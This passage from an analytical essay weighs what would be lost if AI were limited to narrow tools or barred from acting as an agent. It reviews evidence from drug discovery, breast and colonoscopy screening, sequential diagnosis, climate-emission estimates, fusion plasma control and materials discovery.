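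If this is right, restricting AI to narrow tools would give up most of the medical progress that AI could bring in those years. Amodei cites AlphaFold as proof that AI can solve important problems in biology, but he calls it "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". There may be no narrow tool for inventing the next CRISPR, because nobody can train a program on examples of a technique that doesn't exist yet.

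Amodei's CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. He says that biologists had known about the system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. They noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987, but didn't show that these were part of a bacterial immune system until 2007. By 2012 they had turned it into a programmable way to cut DNA. A brilliant researcher might have sped up every stage, but much of the delay came from finding out what the system did, which required experiments.

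McCarty makes this kind of objection in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week. Human cells divide about once a day, and Alzheimer's develops over decades. Biologists still don't know what hundreds of genes do in *E. coli*, the microbe they have studied most, so most of the data an AI would need to simulate a cell don't exist. McCarty also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose lab spent six months finding out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had ruined an experiment. To catch the problem, a robot would have needed to notice an oily film on the dish.

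Amodei accepts much of this. He expects slow experiments to limit even a brilliant AI, so he doubts that it could fit a century of progress into one year. He and McCarty agree that progress depends mainly on better laboratory methods. They disagree about whether more intelligence is what people need to invent those methods. Amodei has worked as a biologist, but he also runs a company that sells general-purpose AI, and his tenfold figure is, as he says himself, a guess. Dogum, who edits a drug-discovery publication, guesses instead that we know too little about biology for even a superintelligence to cure most diseases within ten years.

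### Clinical trials as a bottleneck

McCarty deliberately leaves out clinical trials, which may be the hardest part to speed up. Trials limit the whole process however fast the other steps become. Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and seven years to test and approve. Narrow tools that cut discovery to 18 months would reduce the total from 12 years to 8.5. A general agent that discovered drugs instantly would reduce it to 7, so the narrow tools would already provide 70% of the time savings possible from faster discovery.

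Amodei's best answer is that a virtual biologist would find better drugs and find them sooner. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. When a drug works extremely well, a smaller trial is enough. Regulators also move faster, as they did with the COVID vaccines, which they cleared in nine months.

This is correct about the statistics, so the seven years in the example aren't fixed. But the vaccines had other advantages. Infections were so common that the trials quickly had enough cases to compare, and governments paid for factories before the results were in. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's would have neither advantage by default, and researchers would have to wait for people in the placebo group to become ill. Amodei hopes that AI will eventually produce better animal and cell models, or even simulations, that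 predict more accurately what a drug will do in people, so that companies need fewer rounds of trials. Researchers would still have to check in patients that those predictions were reliable.

Roland attributes the recent slowdown in drug development partly to trouble enrolling patients and to longer gaps between trials. Companies presumably spend much of those gaps on planning, paperwork and raising money. A general-purpose model suits such varied office tasks, so generality might save more time here than in the laboratory. No trial has yet measured how much time such a model would save on this work.

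### Co-Scientist and Robin

Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, and Google's Co-Scientist are the closest things to a virtual biologist with published laboratory results. *Nature* published papers on both in May 2026. Both are built on general-purpose language models and work on deciding what to try, the step where narrow tools have done least.

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language, and several AI agents propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. When researchers asked it about acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, it suggested existing drugs to try, and some of them stopped leukemia cells from growing in laboratory tests. It also proposed drug targets for liver fibrosis, and drugs aimed at some of these targets reduced signs of scarring in small clumps of lab-grown human liver tissue.

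Robin searches the scientific literature, proposes experiments and analyzes the results, while people do the laboratory work. Its developers applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris, and picked out ripasudil, a drug doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Ripasudil made cultured eye cells clear more debris. A follow-up experiment Robin proposed pointed to a possible new target, a protein that pumps fats out of cells.

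Neither project tested its suggestions on patients. Many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish but don't help people with cancer, so these results come well before the stage at which most drugs fail. The specialized systems are ahead on patient results, because rentosertib has been through a controlled trial. But this comparison is unfair because the general-purpose systems are only a year or two old, and a drug that Robin suggested in 2025 could hardly have finished Phase 3 by now.

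Co-Scientist and Robin also show that some of the benefit Amodei hopes for doesn't require a virtual biologist. In both projects, people chose the disease and ran the experiments. They could also have approved every step in between, which would have taken little time compared with growing the cells. Used that way, both systems would satisfy a no-agents boundary but not a narrow-only one.

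## Diagnosis and medical care

Narrow tools already do part of the work of diagnosis, and researchers have tested one in a randomized trial of more than 100,000 women. General-purpose models attempt a much larger part, but so far mostly on simulated patients.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The trial, MASAI, tested AI support for reading mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen for cancer. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to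 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists in the group using AI found 29% more cancers, with 44% less reading and no increase in false positives. A radiologist still looked at every image, so this design could not have cut reading by much more than 50%.

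Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some tumors grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 among women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 among those screened without it, or roughly 82 women compared with 93.

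The trial doesn't establish the 12% cut in interval cancers reported in AusDoc's headline, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. It does show that AI-supported reading is not much worse than double reading. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval is just below that limit. There were also fewer large interval cancers in the AI group (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present that comparison only as descriptive.

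The extra cancers found at screening are also hard to interpret. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, which implies about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. So the AI group had about 76 more cancers at screening but only about 11 fewer in the following two years. Chance may explain some of the gap. The rest of the extra cancers were either tumors that the next screening would have caught, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis, or tumors that never needed treatment. The trial covered only one round of screening, as the medical journal AJMC notes, so its results don't show how many tumors were of each kind.

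The best-established benefit is saved labor. The cancer news site ecancer reports that the researchers think their results could justify adopting AI in screening programs, particularly where staff are short. But less experienced radiologists might get different results, according to AJMC.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Narrow tools can highlight possible growths on the live video. Pu Wang and colleagues' *Real-time automatic detection system increases colonoscopic polyp and adenoma detection rates* (2019) reports a trial of one such tool with 1,058 patients in China. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 29.1% of the patients randomly assigned to the software and 20.3% of the others. Most of the extra adenomas were tiny, so patients probably gained less than the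 difference suggests.

Doctors who get used to such software may become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after the centers started using it. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

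The drop most likely happened because the doctors had come to rely on the software. But the study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the centers did many more colonoscopies in the second, so tired doctors or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

If the effect is real, it weakens the human-completion premise, which assumes that people stay good at the steps they keep. A hospital whose doctors have lost the skill can't easily check the tool or manage without it. But this doesn't favor general-purpose models, because a system that helps with every part of a doctor's work could erode more skills than one that only points out growths.

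### Starting from a complaint

Software that reads mammograms receives a finished image and answers one fixed question, whether the image shows signs of cancer. Most patients arrive without an image or a question that specific, so a doctor starts with a complaint such as fever, thinks of possible causes, and chooses the question or test that would best distinguish them. Each answer changes what to ask next. The doctor also has to weigh further tests against their cost and discomfort, and decide when to stop. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) calls this process sequential diagnosis.

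One case given to Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, involved a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. A general-purpose model working alone pursued a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO raised the possibility early on that the patient had swallowed something in the hospital. When questioned, the patient admitted it, and a test confirmed the diagnosis, for a total cost of $795. No one is likely to commission a narrow tool for detecting hand-sanitizer ingestion.

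Microsoft's researchers built simulations from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult and instructive. The doctor or AI system being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the case file and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. If a requested test isn't in the file, the model makes up a result that fits the rest of the case.

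MAI-DxO uses a general-purpose language model to simulate a panel of five doctors, including one who ranks the possible diagnoses, one who argues against the leading diagnosis, and one who objects to wasteful tests. *Science* published the latest results in October 2026. The figures below for the models working alone and for GPT-5.5 come from a Ukrainian article by Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. The rest come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

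| | Very hard cases | Typical emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (using reference materials on the hard cases) | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | about 80% |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 72% | about 85% |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5.5 | almost 87% | about 85% |

Most of the ability evidently comes from the general-purpose model. With only a short prompt, GPT-5 did almost as well as Microsoft's panel on the hard cases and about equally well on the emergency ones. The panel still cut the estimated cost of a hard case from $8,400 to about $5,400 and added about 15 percentage points to GPT-5.5's score. It also raised the score of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.4% to almost 69%. So a specialized design can help a lot, but this one can't work without a general-purpose model.

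The physicians' 36% is less poor than it looks, because they were generalists working alone. In practice, they would refer many such patients to specialists. Microsoft did not test a team of specialists, which would have been much harder to beat.

An earlier study, also in *Science*, used the records of real emergency patients. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). But youcanknowthings, in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, points out that the headlines were based on a comparison with two physicians, neither of them an emergency doctor, and that listing likely diagnoses from a chart isn't really what emergency doctors do. The model also worked from text alone, while a doctor can see that a patient is pale or hear that she is short of breath.

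### Why the results can't be compared directly

MAI-DxO's 83% and MASAI's 12% measure different things, so they don't show that general-purpose models help patients more than narrow tools do. MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it measured what the tool added to care. Microsoft compared AI with doctors who didn't use it. A correct suggestion helps nobody if the doctor ignores it or had already thought of it. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) quotes David Reich, chief clinical officer of a New York health system, who considers the OpenAI model quite accurate but says it is still an open question how to introduce such systems in ways that improve care.

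The two studies also differ in their patients. Nearly all the women in MASAI were healthy, which makes false alarms a serious concern. The AI-supported radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, but the other 1.5% comes to about 790 false alarms, more than twice the number of cancers they found. Microsoft's hard cases include no healthy people, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who has none. A system that is very good at recognizing rare diseases might do real harm in a general practice if it often diagnosed them in patients with minor complaints.

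The simulated patients were also more helpful than real ones, who forget things and sometimes lie about how much they drink. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, dismisses multiple-choice tests of medical AI because "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (quoted in Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*). The cases used to test his own system are more realistic, but they still open with a short summary, and the language model playing the patient answers in clear clinical language.

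The evidence for general-purpose models in hospitals is newer, but none of this suggests they would fail there, and better evidence is coming. In October 2026, Google published a study that tested AMIE, its conversational diagnostic system, on real emergency visits with doctors supervising live. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will get their usual care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will then compare its advice with the doctors'. The study will show whether the system works with real patients, but not whether they would be healthier if doctors followed its advice.

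### What a set of narrow tools could cover

Narrow tools suit screening, reading images, and warning staff about known dangers such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each of these tasks, the question is the same for every patient, the data come in a standard form, and doctors usually learn the right answer later, so developers can collect examples to train on. These tasks are large parts of medicine and fit the specification premise well.

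Other parts of medical care are much harder to list in advance. A tired patient who has lost weight could have depression, diabetes, cancer or dozens of other conditions, and which narrow tool to use depends on what the doctor already suspects. When a patient has several illnesses, the treatment for one can make another worse. Twenty common chronic diseases make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and nobody is going to build and test a tool for each. Patients also ask questions that no developer would predict, such as whether they can fly to a wedding a week after surgery.

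Nori and colleagues recount that researchers built expert-level narrow tools for sequential diagnosis decades ago, covering kidney disease, pathology and trauma care. Few hospitals adopted them, largely because experts had to supply detailed probabilities linking each finding to each disease. Building such a tool for every field took too much work, so the supply premise can fail even where narrow tools can do the task. A general-purpose model could probably supply many of those probabilities today, but a narrow-only boundary would exclude it.

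A model trained only on medicine might avoid this problem. Microsoft is working with the Mayo Clinic on a foundation model for healthcare, which it plans to release in 2027. If a model trained from scratch on medical data could match GPT-5.5, a narrow-only boundary would mean losing far less value. If developers have to start from a general-purpose model, as with the hospital X-ray system discussed earlier, the boundary excludes the result.

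If AI were limited to narrow tools, patients with puzzling symptoms would still see a doctor. They would lose any improvement a general-purpose model might bring, but nobody has yet measured how such a model affects patients' health.

### Advice without agents

A no-agents boundary would keep most of this improvement. MAI-DxO only asks questions, requests tests and names a diagnosis, although it plans several steps ahead like an agent. A doctor can approve each test before it is done, and as with Co-Scientist, approval would take little time compared with waiting for the results. The boundary would also allow chatbots that answer patients' questions or suggest treatment plans for a doctor to sign.

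The boundary would rule out more of AI's benefits between appointments. A general agent could look after thousands of patients at once, chasing late test results, booking scans and changing doses overnight. Microsoft seems to want something closer to this. According to Сизов, it defines "medical superintelligence" as outperforming the best human-led health systems at both medical reasoning and coordinating every stage of care. Some of that work doesn't need a general agent. Automated insulin pumps already adjust doses for people with diabetes without asking a doctor each time, and every boundary allows them.

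Having a person approve each step is also easy only where someone is available to do it. Clinics with too few trained staff, including some in Kenya where clinicians already use an AI assistant, may not have that person.

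## Energy, climate, fusion and new materials

Narrow tools already forecast the output of wind farms, plan delivery routes and adjust the heating in office buildings. These jobs fit the specification premise well, because an engineer can measure a forecasting error or a fuel bill. Two groups of researchers have estimated how much such tools could cut greenhouse gas emissions if people used them widely. AI's value in fusion power and new materials is more speculative. It has had some impressive technical successes in both, but few have reached customers.

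### The IEA's estimate

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, made the more cautious estimate. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) puts the potential saving at 1.4 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2035, or about 5% of energy-related emissions according to its summary and about 4% according to its detailed chapter.

The analysts started with AI applications that companies already use and based their savings estimates on real cases. For instance, better route planning or smoother driving makes vehicles 5–10% more efficient, and better control of heating and cooling can save a building around 10% of its energy. They then judged how much of each sector could adopt the tools by 2035, allowing for regional differences in digital infrastructure.

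The basic calculation of an emissions cut multiplies total emissions by the share of users who adopt a tool and by the percentage each adopter saves. If trucks emit 2 billion tons a year and route-planning software cuts a fleet's emissions by 8%, then the software cuts 96 million tons a year if 60% of fleets use it. The same software cuts only 16 million tons if 10% of fleets use it.

The IEA's figure is therefore a modelled estimate of what is possible if companies and governments overcome many of the barriers to adoption. The IEA's *AI and climate change* warns that "there is currently no momentum" that could ensure they do, and that the real effect in 2035 could be marginal.

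The estimate also leaves out any breakthroughs AI might bring, which makes it too low, and rebound effects, which probably make it too high. A rebound effect occurs when people use more of something because it has become cheaper or more convenient. The IEA calculates that AI could cut the cost of a new deepwater oil project by up to 10%, which might lead people to burn more oil. Driverless cars could also draw passengers away from trains and buses.

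### Why Stern and colleagues find more

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimate that AI could cut emissions by 3.2–5.4 billion tons a year by 2035, roughly two to four times the IEA's figure. The two estimates aren't directly comparable because they cover mostly different emissions, with cars the main overlap. The IEA counts carbon dioxide from energy use in industry, transport and buildings. Stern and colleagues count emissions from power generation, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles, and include other greenhouse gases, such as methane from cattle.

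| Sector | Cut in 2035 (billion tons a year) | What AI has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 | Solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more electricity from the same equipment |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | Alternative proteins reach 18–50% of the market, compared with 8–14% without AI |
| Light road vehicles | 0.5–0.6 | People share more rides, and electric cars gain 25–28 percentage points of adoption |
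| Total | 3.2–5.4 | |

They also allow for new inventions, which the IEA excludes. They assume AI will find cheaper battery compositions and tastier proteins early enough for people to buy them in large quantities by 2035.

Stern and colleagues predicted how many people would buy each low-carbon product by rating it on affordability, attractiveness and accessibility. Each rating was one of five colors, from dark red (−2 points) to dark green (2 points). They weighted the ratings differently in each sector and matched the resulting score to a point on an S-shaped curve based on the history of similar technologies. Adoption on such a curve rises slowly at first, quickly once ordinary buyers take up the product, and slowly again when most people have it. The researchers then judged how AI would improve the ratings by 2035 and read the new market share off the curve.

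The less ambitious scenario assumes that AI improves the taste and texture of alternative proteins, which raises their market share to 18–33%. In the most ambitious scenario, AI also makes them as cheap as ordinary meat and dairy in every category, and their share reaches 27–50%. Alternative proteins account for nearly all of the gap between 3.2 and 5.4 billion tons, and for more than half of the higher figure.

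So the top of the range depends mainly on what people will choose to eat. A narrow tool may well find a protein with the right texture, but people would have to change their diets extraordinarily fast for the world to get half of its meat and dairy from substitutes by 2035, and no protein model can predict whether they will. The color ratings are judgments, and the researchers have not openly published the underlying data, so others can't easily test how much the answer depends on those ratings.

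The figure for electricity also looks high. One way to get more from a wind or solar farm is to reduce curtailment, which is when operators turn down the output because the grid can't use it. The IEA calculates that cutting average curtailment by one percentage point would avoid about 120 million tons of emissions in 2035. To save 1.8 billion tons this way, AI would have to cut curtailment by about 15 points, and most grids curtail far less than that. Better siting and maintenance might make up part of the difference.

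Nearly everything in both estimates comes from prediction, optimization or a search for better molecules, all of which narrow tools can do. Neither study compared narrow tools with general-purpose models, but few, if any, of the large items in either estimate seem to need a general agent.

### What slows adoption

A year later, the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimated that existing AI applications could save 13.5 exajoules by 2035, or about 3% of the energy consumers use worldwide. More than half of the savings would come from industry. The IEA again found that adoption was the limit. Most successes so far have been individual cases, and energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle.

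Other obstacles have little to do with how good the software is. Only about 43% of the world's electricity meters and 10–15% of its gas meters are smart meters, so much of the data that AI would learn from doesn't exist. Many regulated utilities earn a fixed return on the money they invest in equipment, which gives them a reason to build a new power line even when cheap software could get more out of the old one. Nicholas Stern similarly said in a London School of Economics (LSE) press release that companies may have only weak commercial reasons to use AI for these purposes unless governments step in.

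General-purpose models could help with the skills shortage, though no AI system can change how a regulator pays a utility. A cement plant that can't hire a data scientist could ask a chatbot to write the program that connects its sensors to a forecasting tool, or to sort out 20 years of badly labelled records. A no-agents boundary would allow this if an engineer checked and ran the code. A general agent might do the whole job more cheaply. But security obligations already limit grid operators' use of AI in their control systems, and an agent that acts on its own would presumably worry them more.

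General-purpose models also cause emissions. The IEA says the large models behind chatbots and image generators are the main reason data centers are using more electricity, while the models that energy companies use for optimization are often far smaller. It expects data centers to emit around 350 million tons in 2035 from all their computing, including AI.

Narrow tools' share of AI's climate benefit could in principle exceed 100%, because general-purpose models might add more emissions than they cut. Suppose that narrow tools cut emissions by 1.4 billion tons, and that general-purpose models would cut another 0.1 billion but add 0.2 billion through their own electricity use. The net saving would be 1.4 billion tons with narrow tools alone and 1.3 billion with both, so the narrow share would be about 108%. The share would fall below 100% if general-purpose models sped up adoption a little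 more than assumed here, or helped to invent one important clean technology.

### Controlling a fusion plasma

Fusion could be such a technology. It releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. The leading design is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius, away from the walls. Instabilities can grow within milliseconds, as *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) explains, so the system that controls the magnets has to be fast and precise.

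Engineers traditionally designed separate controllers and tuned them for each new plasma shape. Reinforcement learning replaces much of that work with trial and error. A program tries commands in a simulated tokamak, receives a score for how close the plasma is to its target, and learns which commands score well.

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) showed that a neural network can control the plasma in a real fusion machine. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained the network in simulation, then connected it to a tokamak in Lausanne, where it adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several difficult shapes, and in one experiment it kept two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

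Researchers have since tried to prevent instabilities. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect, which can let the plasma escape. Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a model to predict the risk of this instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead. On DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, their controller kept the risk low by using these predictions to adjust the plasma's heating and shape.

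In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) tested a controller for the start-up phase, when the plasma is small and touches the inner wall. The controller has to increase the current, enlarge the plasma and move it off the wall into its final shape. In 1,024 simulated tests on a model of EAST, a Chinese tokamak, it reached the final type of shape in 86% of tests and still held it at the end of the 1.2-second run in 58%. In tests with the highest target currents, it lasted to the end only 28% of the time, although the researchers think some of those targets may be physically impossible.

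Their account also shows that specifying a goal can take a lot of work, even for a narrow tool. If the score had simply added up the objectives, the controller could have neglected one and made up the points on another, so the researchers based the score mostly on whichever objective was going worst. The controller could also have scored comfortably by leaving the plasma against the wall and never attempting the risky move, so they added a bonus for making that move. Plasma control fits the specification premise only because experts worked out what to reward.

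DeepMind is working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. CFS hopes SPARC will be the first tokamak to produce more power from fusion than it takes to sustain the reaction. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes a fast plasma simulator, TORAX, that lets CFS run millions of virtual experiments before it turns SPARC on. The partners are also studying whether reinforcement learning can be used to sweep the plasma's exhaust heat back and forth along the wall, so no single spot takes all of it.

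In October 2025, CFS expected SPARC to be fully on in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). Google isn't a neutral judge of the project's prospects. Its parent company has invested in CFS and agreed to buy 200 megawatts from the first commercial plant, according to Commercial Fusion's *DeepMind and CFS announce research partnership*.

### What better control leaves unsolved

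A fusion power plant needs much more than a stable plasma. Fusion reactions release fast neutrons, which have no electric charge, so the magnets can't hold them. The neutrons hit the reactor wall and gradually damage it. Engineers need materials that can survive this for years, but no existing facility can test samples under the neutron bombardment that a power plant would produce.

Fuel is another problem, because most designs use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that hardly exists in nature. A plant producing one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms in a year of continuous operation, while the world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms. Plants will therefore have to make their own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which nobody has done at the necessary scale.

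Someone also has to build the plant and sell its electricity at a price that competes with solar, wind and gas. NEI Magazine reports that CFS plans a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia and expects to connect it to the grid in the early 2030s. Even if it meets that schedule, one plant will make almost no difference to global emissions in 2035, so fusion hardly affects the narrow share by that date under any boundary, though it might matter a great deal by 2050.

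A general agent would add little to controlling the plasma itself, because a large language model responds far too slowly. The controller would have to be a small specialized program, but agents could be more useful in designing it. Google DeepMind says it can search for good ways to run SPARC either with reinforcement learning or with AlphaEvolve, which uses a general-purpose language model to write and improve programs. Limiting AI to narrow tools would rule out AlphaEvolve but not reinforcement learning.

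General-purpose models could also help with paperwork. The IEA describes an American project to train AI tools on more than 28,000 documents from past environmental reviews, in the hope of speeding up permits for energy projects. An agent might also coordinate suppliers and redesign components, which could save years in a project with thousands of parts. But test samples would still have to spend years under neutron bombardment.

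### New crystals on paper

Like fusion reactor walls, better batteries, solar cells and carbon-capture systems depend on finding substances with the right properties, and chemists have tried only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The IEA says researchers have produced 0.01% of possible next-generation solar materials.

The best-known attempt to search faster is GNoME, a narrow tool that DeepMind built to predict which crystals are stable. A crystal is stable in this sense if it can't reach a lower energy by breaking down into other materials. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how GNoME generated candidates, largely by swapping elements in known crystals, and used a neural network to estimate the energy of each. The most promising candidates went on to a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics, and the results became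 new training data for the network.

GNoME found 2.2 million structures that looked stable when compared with the materials already on record. Stern and colleagues repeat this figure and say it is over 45 times the number previously identified. But when DeepMind's researchers compared the new crystals with one another, many turned out to be less stable than other new ones. That left 381,000, or about eight times the previous 48,000. Other scientists had independently made 736 of GNoME's stable structures, so some of its predictions were clearly right.

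In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) reviewed the compounds GNoME predicted and found little evidence that any were at once new, credible and useful. Many were trivial variations on known materials, and some contained radioactive elements so scarce that no manufacturer would use them. They also objected to calling the predictions "materials" at all, because a material must have a use and GNoME had predicted only whether the crystals were stable.

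This case calls the specification premise into question. The developers optimized for stability because it is easy to score, but stability alone doesn't make a crystal useful. A battery maker needs one that also conducts ions, survives thousands of charges, doesn't catch fire, and is cheap to make by the ton. Narrow tools can predict some of these properties, but each property needs its own data, and for many of them there is little.

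### A-Lab and its successors

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to automate the next step. Software proposed a recipe for each target compound based on patterns in published papers. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and examined the product with X-rays. Another program interpreted the results, and if the recipe had failed, the system tried a different one. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

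Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. The automated reading of the X-ray patterns was often poor. Many of the predicted compounds had two elements arranged in a regular order, whereas in the real samples the elements were probably mixed at random across the same positions. Chemists already knew many of those disordered versions. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a human could analyze the samples better, but said that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a fair defense of the automation, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the materials were new.

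The same problem came up in 2025 with Microsoft's MatterGen, which generates crystals with requested properties instead of screening a list of candidates. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, used it to generate materials with a target stiffness of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory then made one of them, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured its stiffness at 169 gigapascals, reasonably close to the target. But Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, pointed out that chemists had reported a disordered version of the compound in 1972, and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

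Other results are closer to practical use. The IEA reports that AI helped an American laboratory predict the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the standard calculation. One candidate could reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70%. That saving is still only potential, and the IEA noted in its earlier report that bringing a product to market is often harder than discovering it.

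A robotic laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced a stronger result, because it tested performance directly. *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes a system called CRESt that searched for a better fuel-cell catalyst. Over three months, it explored more than 900 combinations of elements and ran about 3,500 tests. The best catalyst contained eight elements and delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium.

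CRESt relies partly on general-purpose models, which let it take instructions in ordinary language, draw on published papers when choosing what to try, and use cameras to spot mistakes such as a misplaced sample. A narrow-only boundary would exclude it in this form, but would allow the algorithm that picks each new recipe and the robots that carry it out. People still did much of the troubleshooting, so the system is closer to a capable assistant than to an independent scientist.

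A-Lab's problems suggest where more general systems could help. The software was good at proposing recipes but bad at detecting doubtful results and compounds that somebody had already made. A general-purpose model that has read the chemical literature might catch such errors. Human experts did catch them, and checking 41 compounds by hand is feasible. But checking GNoME's 381,000 predictions at an hour each would take one person about 190 working years, so the human-completion premise weakens as narrow tools produce more candidates.

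Even perfect judgment wouldn't remove the need to make the materials. At A-Lab's pace of 58 attempts in 17 days, one laboratory would take about 300 years to try all 381,000 candidates. A good agent would skip most of them, which could save a lot of time, but a narrow tool that predicted both stability and usefulness would also shorten the list.

### The study that MIT disowned

For a few months, a working paper by a doctoral student at MIT seemed to be excellent evidence that narrow tools lead to more new products. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company, which had supposedly given teams access to a materials-design tool in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and created 17% more new product prototypes.

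The paper seemed to answer most of the critics' objections to GNoME and A-Lab. It followed discoveries through to products, and the random order meant that better teams couldn't explain the difference. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, because the best were better at recognizing which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing. That would have been important evidence about the human-completion premise. Newspapers covered the findings, and two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised them.

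In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts about the paper with the two economists, who took them to the university. MIT reviewed the paper confidentially and announced in May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public archive where it had appeared and from the journal that was considering it. MIT didn't explain publicly what it had found, citing student privacy rules. The author was no longer at the university.

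None of the paper's numbers should now count for or against narrow tools. An honest study might find a similar effect, a much smaller one or none, but no study of comparable scope has replaced the paper. Its problems are also a reason to be careful with other evidence on energy and materials. Outsiders couldn't check the paper's claims because the company was anonymous and the data were private. Many success stories about AI in energy come from companies that sell or use the tools, and outsiders often can't check those either.

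## Benefits for poor countries

Many poor countries have never had enough of the skilled professionals that rich countries worry AI will replace. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average for the mostly rich members of the OECD. In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) argue that because of such shortages, AI could change poor countries as much as mobile phones did.

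Narrow tools have mostly given people information that nobody was providing before, such as river flood warnings, while general-purpose models have mostly given advice that people in richer places get from a doctor, teacher or consultant. Researchers have tested both kinds in the field, but not against each other on the same problem.

### Rivers without gauges

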